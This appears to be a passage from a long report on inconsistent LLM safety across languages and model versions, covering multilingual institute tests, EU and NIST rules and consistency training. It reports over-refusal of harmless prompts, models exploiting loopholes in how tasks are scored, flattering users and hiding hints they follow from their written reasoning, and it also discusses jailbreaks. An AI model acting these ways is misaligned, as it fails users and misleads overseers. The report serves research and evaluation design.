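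AI companies' notice periods make it hard to plan for a model's withdrawal. New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of AI hiring tools, and an audit can serve as evidence for up to a year. Facchini examined the documents of six providers and found that none promised a year's notice before withdrawing a model, so the model behind a hiring tool could be withdrawn while the tool's audit is still in use. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice for the kind of model in the study but gave three. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash while keeping the old name available. Google announced this on its website but not in the responses.

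Facchini studied investment decisions, so the results don't show that any model became less safe. The 2025 responses also don't include a record of which model answered, so the cause of GPT-4.1's change is unknown. But the same problem applies to a safety audit of a hosted model, because the company can change the model after the audit ends.

### What governments found in ten languages

Government AI safety institutes have begun to develop joint tests that cover languages besides English. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one Llama model in late 2024. One of their three tests measured the model's abilities in 14 languages. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together.

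*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger exercise that tested safety. Public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise.

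The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. A third model judged the answers, and people who knew each language then checked them. When they disagreed with the model, their decision counted.

Vij and colleagues found that, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. They kept the two models anonymous in the results. Most other languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. An answer could also be rated unacceptable because it was irrelevant, even if it wasn't dangerous.

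The results support the idea that failures cluster. Models handled jailbreaks worst across the languages, and at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In most languages, models did best at protecting intellectual property. English did worse than the other languages on privacy, so it was not always the safest.

The Cantonese results also show how an average can hide flips. The models gave an acceptable answer only in English about as often as they gave one only in Cantonese, so the overall rates were similar even though individual users got different protection.

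The judge model was not reliable enough to work alone, and a company that relied on such a judge could miss the failures that matter most. Its ratings differed from people's on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Its most common error was to accept an answer because it opened with a warning, even though the answer then gave harmful details. In one case, a user had a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model being tested advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what condition the hair had to be in.

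Even people need to know which country's rules apply. The Canadian team found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for a copyright violation under Canadian law because the poem's copyright had expired there, so a refusal would have been unnecessary.

Vij and colleagues used one run per language, after repeated trial runs in a few languages gave similar results. They recommend several runs in every language and prompts that fit the local culture. The exercise is more useful as a method than as a ranking of languages.

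### What the EU and NIST require

The EU's AI Act has a rule on consistency, but it covers only "high-risk" systems and does not apply yet. High-risk systems include tools for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in some regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and their instructions must state how accurate they are.

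Article 15 requires consistency only "in those respects", not identical answers, so a hiring tool could phrase its reports differently each time if its accuracy stayed at an appropriate level. The article doesn't mention languages, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose. A company that sells a hiring tool for use in both French and Polish would therefore struggle to justify much lower accuracy in Polish.

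The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 15, which will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market before those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

A general assistant that gives a voter the wrong deadline would usually fall outside Article 15, because its maker did not intend it for a high-risk use. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Companies covered by Article 15 may find it hard to show that a system stays consistent throughout its life if another company can change the underlying model.

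NIST's framework is voluntary, but its terms help to describe what has gone wrong.

| Term | NIST's meaning, in brief | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Works as required for a given time under given conditions | A model refuses a Telugu request on Monday and answers the same request on Tuesday |
| Robustness | Keeps its level of performance in varied circumstances | It refuses a request in English and answers it in Telugu |
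| Safety | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | The answer contains instructions for a poison |
| Fairness | Manages harmful bias and discrimination | Telugu speakers get more needless refusals |

One answer can fail in several of these ways. The terms describe the kind of failure but not its severity. The definitions may also change, because NIST is revising the framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the White House instructed the agency in a July 2025 plan to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects.

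### How serious is the failure?

The four tests for fair adaptation help decide whether a difference is a defect. A company then has to decide how serious the defect is, which depends on how much harm it could do, how many people it could affect, whether anyone would notice, and whether anyone could undo the harm.

Adding up scores for these four factors would be a mistake, because a low score on one could cancel out a possible death. It is better to start with severity:

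- **Low severity**, such as annoyance or a slightly worse answer, is a matter of quality or fairness. It may still be urgent if it affects many people.
- **Medium severity**, such as losing money or a vote, is a safety failure if the problem affects many people, is hard to notice and is hard to undo. Otherwise it is a serious defect.
- **High severity**, such as death or serious injury, makes the problem a safety failure even if it affects one person.

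The table applies these rules to three examples.

| | Changed tone | Wrong voting deadline | Missed refusal of a request for a poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Low | Medium | High |
| People affected | Possibly everyone who uses that language | Voters who ask in that language | Few users, but possibly many victims |
| Detectability | Hard for a user who sees one answer, easy in a comparison | Hard, because the answer looks normal | Hard, because the user has no reason to report it |
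| Reversibility | Easy, since the user can ask again | Possible only before the deadline | Impossible once the user has the instructions |
| Result | Quality or fairness | Safety failure if the error is systematic | Safety failure |

A change in tone counts as more severe if it affects what the user does. A cheerful reply to someone describing chest pain could delay a call for an ambulance, so it would count as high severity.

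The harm from a wrong answer about the voting deadline depends on whether the error is random or systematic. If sampling produces one wrong date in thousands of answers, the error is serious for the voter who receives it but affects few people. If the model regularly gives the wrong date in Spanish, the error could affect a whole community. In the ISD study, outdated or false answers to ordinary voting questions were 6 percentage points more common in Spanish than in English. At that rate, 10,000 voters asking one question each in Spanish would receive about 600 more such answers than 10,000 asking in English.

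Some people would still call the wrong deadline a failure of accuracy or fairness rather than safety, since nobody is physically hurt. That is reasonable, as long as the company treats the error as urgently as a safety failure and corrects it before the election.

A missed refusal is not always a safety failure. If a model's rules forbid it to quote a whole song and it does so in one language, the harm is small and the copyright owner can seek compensation. When users ask how to make a poison, even a very low failure rate matters. A model that receives 10,000 such requests a month and wrongly answers 0.1% of them gives dangerous help ten times. The company can't take back those instructions by correcting the model afterwards.

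## Can inconsistency be reduced without erasing differences that should remain?

For the most part, developers can reduce inconsistency without erasing differences that should remain, but someone has to decide beforehand which answers should match. Training a model to treat different versions of a request alike has sharply reduced some failures. But it can also increase refusals of harmless requests, copy a bad answer to every version of a question, or replace a correct local answer with an American one.

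### How consistency training works

Consistency training starts with pairs of prompts that should get the same response, such as a harmful request in plain words and the same request in a disguised form. Suppose a model refuses the plain version with probability p and the disguised version with probability q. Training tries to minimise a number called the loss, and a simple loss for this pair is:

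L = (p − q)²

This equals the excess disagreement over the noise baseline. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.35, the loss is 0.36. The developer wants training to reduce it to zero by raising q to 0.95, but the loss is also zero if p falls to 0.35 or if both end up at 0.65. In that last case, the model would help with 35% of the plain requests, compared with 5% before.

The developer can prevent this by using the plain version's refusal rate as a fixed target t and training only the disguised version, with L = (q − t)². The loss is then zero only when q is 0.95. But if the model had refused the plain request just 5% of the time, the same method would teach it to comply with the disguised one too, so a fixed target helps only if someone has checked that it is right.

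Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They grouped prompts with the same intent. Some versions used a format that a simple program could mark, such as multiple choice. The others were open-ended, so a second model had to judge the answers, which is less reliable. One penalty pulled all the versions towards each other, while another pulled only the open-ended versions towards the program-marked ones. The table gives results for safety prompts built differently from those in training.

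| Training | Prompts answered acceptably | Groups with every version answered acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| No consistency penalty | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| All versions pulled together | 62.3% | 8.8% |
| Open-ended versions pulled towards a fixed target | 88.2% | 60.8% |

Pulling all the versions together worked worse than doing nothing. The fixed target worked much better, though about four in ten groups still had at least one bad answer. When Wang and colleagues made this penalty too strong, accuracy fell, probably because the model began to ignore real differences between prompts.

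### Benefits and costs in a commercial model

Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two forms of this training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). In the first, the model answers the plain prompt, and training makes it more likely to give that answer to the disguised prompt. The loss is −log P(y | x′), where y is the answer to the plain prompt and x′ is the disguised prompt. The second compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. Its loss is the average squared distance between the activations for the two prompts.

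Irpan and colleagues used only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered in disguised form, to make sure the target was trustworthy. On one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 67.8% of disguised harmful requests before training on answers and 2.9% after it. The next table averages two tests of harmful requests and two of harmless requests that look harmful.

| What the training matched | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
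|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Training on answers gave much better protection, but the model refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because all 191 harmless prompts in the two tests resemble dangerous ones. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such prompts to the training data would reduce over-refusal, but they did not try it.

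Both forms also made the model less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer, without lowering its score on a general knowledge test. The target answers come from the current model, so if a company changes its rules and retrains the model to follow them, it can generate new targets instead of rewriting thousands of old examples.

### When the target is bad

According to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), Pres and colleagues argue that consistency across inputs is a general principle of alignment, and that flattery and factual contradictions are special cases of inconsistency. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) provides evidence against relying on that principle alone. Africa and Mani trained open models to misbehave, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows how the two kinds that Google DeepMind tested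 changed the rate of each fault.

| Fault | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| General misbehaviour learned from narrow bad advice | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Flattery increased because these models often flattered the user even when answering the plain prompts, and the training copied that fault. The increase was statistically clear only for activations. Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually answered the plain prompts well, so these results don't contradict theirs.

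The effect also depended on the model's earlier training. Across the other methods, consistency training raised flattery by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. In the versions that had, the average change was −0.2 points. Consistency training is therefore riskier when developers use it early, before the model has learned good behaviour.

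Africa and Mani also tested for harmful compliance, scored from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Other kinds of further training might have had a similar effect, but a developer should still repeat its safety tests afterwards.

Training a model to match whole answers can also hide a problem. Suppose a user hints at a wrong answer, and the model mentions the hint in its written reasoning before following it. A reader can see what went wrong. But the answer to the same question without the hint never mentions one, so a model trained to copy that answer may stop mentioning the hint and still follow it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found this in both models they tested.

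Their alternative matches only how often the model picks the suggested answer with and without the hint. Suppose it picks that answer 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without. Each answer to the prompt with the hint then gets a reward of −(0.40 − 0.05)(T − 0.40), where T is 1 if the model picks the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. Picking the suggested answer gets −0.21, and picking any other gets +0.14. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

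On new kinds of hint, this method reduced hint-following at least as much as copying whole answers did, and the models mentioned hints about as often as before or more often. It was less successful on the kind of hint used in training, which one of the two models mentioned less often afterwards. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs many answers to estimate each rate, and Imran and colleagues generated 128 per prompt.

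### Do refusals transfer between languages?

A company would save a lot of work if it could train a model to refuse harmful requests in English and have the refusals carry over to other languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this in 12 European languages. They took two Llama models whose refusals other developers had removed and trained them to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer. They trained some versions on English examples only and others equally on all 12 languages.

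| Model and training | Average harmful compliance | Worst language | Answers in the prompt's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, no new training | 59.4% | Polish, 79.0% | 91% |
| 8 billion, English only | 2.5% | Latvian, 6.2% | 68% |
| 8 billion, all 12 languages | 3.5% | Slovak, 9.2% | 68% |
| 70 billion parameters, no new training | 67.9% | Polish, 88.9% | 100% |
| 70 billion, English only | 5.1% | Slovenian, 19.8% | 100% |
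| 70 billion, all 12 languages | 0.5% | Slovenian, 1.5% | 99% |

Refusals transferred surprisingly well from English. In the smaller model, English examples alone reduced harmful compliance in Slovak from 62% to less than 4%. Transfer into English was weaker. After learning only from Latvian examples, the smaller model still gave harmful help for 35% of English requests.

After training in English alone, the larger model still helped with almost one in five harmful requests in Slovenian. Training in all 12 languages nearly eliminated this, but it also used 12 times as many examples, so the extra languages may not account for all of the improvement. These models had also been able to refuse harmful requests before other developers removed that ability, and restoring it may be easier than teaching it for the first time.

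The smaller model often replied in the wrong language. After English-only training, it answered 23% of Slovak prompts in Slovak, down from 74%. Training in all 12 languages raised the Slovak figure to 63%, but the share of French prompts answered in French fell from 98% to 22%. The safety test counts a refusal in English as a success, even if a Slovak user who asked about suicide can't read it.

The test also contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore gave the models 50 everyday writing tasks in each language, and another model scored the results from 1 to 5. In the six lower-resource languages, the larger model's average correctness score fell from 4.15 to 3.48 after English-only training and to 3.31 after training in all 12 languages. Its scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely changed, so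 the loss would not have been visible from that test alone.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own behaviour in English as the fixed target. One copy of the model receives a harmful question in both English and Bengali, reasons in English and answers in Bengali. A second copy receives only the Bengali question and learns to match the first copy's probability for each token. This method doesn't require anyone to write example answers in Bengali.

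Qin and colleagues report that their method protects better than existing ones, including in languages they left out of training. Their comparison also shows that average safety can improve while some languages see no improvement or get worse. In one Qwen model, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 21.7% to 17.1%, but left the rate in Swahili at about 95% and raised the rate in Javanese from 20% to 36%.

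### A shared fact and a local one

Making answers in other languages match the English ones is reasonable for refusing to help with a bomb, but a poor approach to questions whose answers depend on the country. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) illustrates this with the percentage of the human body that is water, which is the same in every language, and the emergency number, which is not. The probabilities below are invented.

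| Question | Answer | Probability in English | Probability in Korean | Loss, (p − q)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What percentage of the body is water? | About 60% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| What number do I call for an ambulance? | 911 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

Suppose a developer trains the Korean answers to match the English ones. The model's chance of answering the water question correctly in Korean rises from 60% to 90%. But its chance of giving 911 as the ambulance number rises from 10% to 95%, which leaves at most 5% for 119, the correct number in South Korea. The loss is also eight times larger for the ambulance question, so the training acts more strongly to remove this difference, which should remain, than to correct the water answer.

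Han and colleagues measured this trade-off by testing four methods of bringing a Gemma model's languages closer together. Across six languages, average accuracy on general knowledge rose by 0.3 to 2.3 points, depending on the method. Accuracy on questions about local life fell with every method, by up to 3.4 points. After the three methods that involved training, the model also chose answers associated with the United States or Britain more often, so it had not simply become more neutral.

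However, the test of local knowledge treats language as a reliable guide to country. Han and colleagues removed phrases such as "in Greece" from the questions, then counted the answer for Spain as correct when the question was in Spanish and the answer for South Korea as correct when it was in Korean. The answer for Spain would often serve a user in Mexico badly. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from models guessing the country from the language less often, which is not always bad.

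Han and colleagues recovered some of the local knowledge by adjusting the models' activations while they were running. They adjusted a middle layer to improve shared facts and a deeper layer to improve local answers. Both improved, but the models that had gone through the strongest alignment training did not fully recover.

Developers can avoid much of the conflict by naming the country in the training questions. "What number do I call for an ambulance in South Korea?" has the same answer in every language, so developers can safely train the model to answer 119 in all of them. If a question names no country, they can train the model to list the likely numbers and ask where the user is, whatever the language. The model then learns to connect the number with the country rather than the language.

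### Cheaper measures

A company can also change a model's instructions without retraining it. Chen and colleagues found that explicit rubrics partly improved models' judgement of the values in other people's answers, although the models still struggled with detailed checks. This is only indirect evidence about how rubrics affect a model's own answers. Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 provide more direct evidence, since harmful responses were much rarer with the claude.ai system prompt than without it, but the tests don't show which instructions made the difference.

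Asking for the user's country helps when the answer depends on it, but it takes the user time. If an assistant assumes German speakers live in Germany and is wrong for one user in seven, asking everyone means six unnecessary questions for each wrong guess prevented. That is worthwhile for inheritance tax but not for a cake recipe. Putting the country in the system prompt avoids the question, but the assistant will then sometimes mention the country in unrelated answers.

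For a few sensitive subjects, such as overdoses or voting deadlines, a company can write a fixed policy or even a fixed answer and have native speakers translate it. This works only if the system recognises the subject in every language and replies in the right one. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to less than 2% of requests in every language, but almost always refused with the same English sentence. Less than 1% of its replies to German prompts were in German.

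When an AI leaves something out of an answer for legal reasons, a notice can tell users that something is missing, though answers will still differ between places. A company could measure the notice's effect by showing people an answer with or without it, then asking whether they think the answer is complete and whether they would look elsewhere.

Smaller models can also translate a question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' tests, this made the 8-billion-parameter models' answers in lower-resource languages more fluent and correct, but it did not help the 70-billion-parameter models. The translated question would need to include the user's country, or a Korean user might still be told to call 911.

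### A test for both kinds of question

These results suggest testing every change on two sets of questions, one where the answers must agree and one where they may differ. People should label the questions before seeing any answers, so they aren't tempted to excuse a difference afterwards. They can use the four tests for fair adaptation to decide what may differ, and they should write down what a good answer contains.

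| Question | Label | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| What percentage of the body is water? | Must agree | The same correct figure in every language |
| What number do I call for an ambulance? | May differ | A number that works where the user is, or a list by country |
| What number do I call for an ambulance in South Korea? | Must agree | 119 in every language |
| A request for instructions to make a poison | Must agree | A refusal in the user's language |
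| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | Must agree | The same warnings, without a refusal |

The company should report results for the two sets separately. Suppose training raises the pass rate on "must agree" questions from 80% to 90% but lowers it on "may differ" questions from 70% to 55%. A single agreement score would rise, so the training could look like a success.

Native speakers should check the questions and a sample of the answers in each language. When Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed 1,200 of their training examples, a researcher read machine translations into English. Reading translations can reveal a dangerous answer but not one that sounds unnatural in Slovak. The native speakers should also record whether each reply is in the user's language.

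Repeating each question shows how much of the disagreement is noise. Asking 200 questions ten times in each of ten languages would give the company 20,000 answers. A model could label them all, and people could read 100 per language as well as every apparent flip on a dangerous request. The company should count flips in each direction separately, because they can cancel out in an average.

Testers should collect answers from the serving stack that customers use, with the same system prompt, filters, hardware and settings. If a result changes unexpectedly, engineers can rerun the test with batch-invariant kernels to check whether rounding was the cause.

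After any consistency training, the company should repeat the whole test with new wordings and at least one language it left out of training. It should also check whether the model still mentions hints that influence its answers. It should not release the new version if harmful compliance has risen in any language by more than the noise baseline, even if the average has improved.
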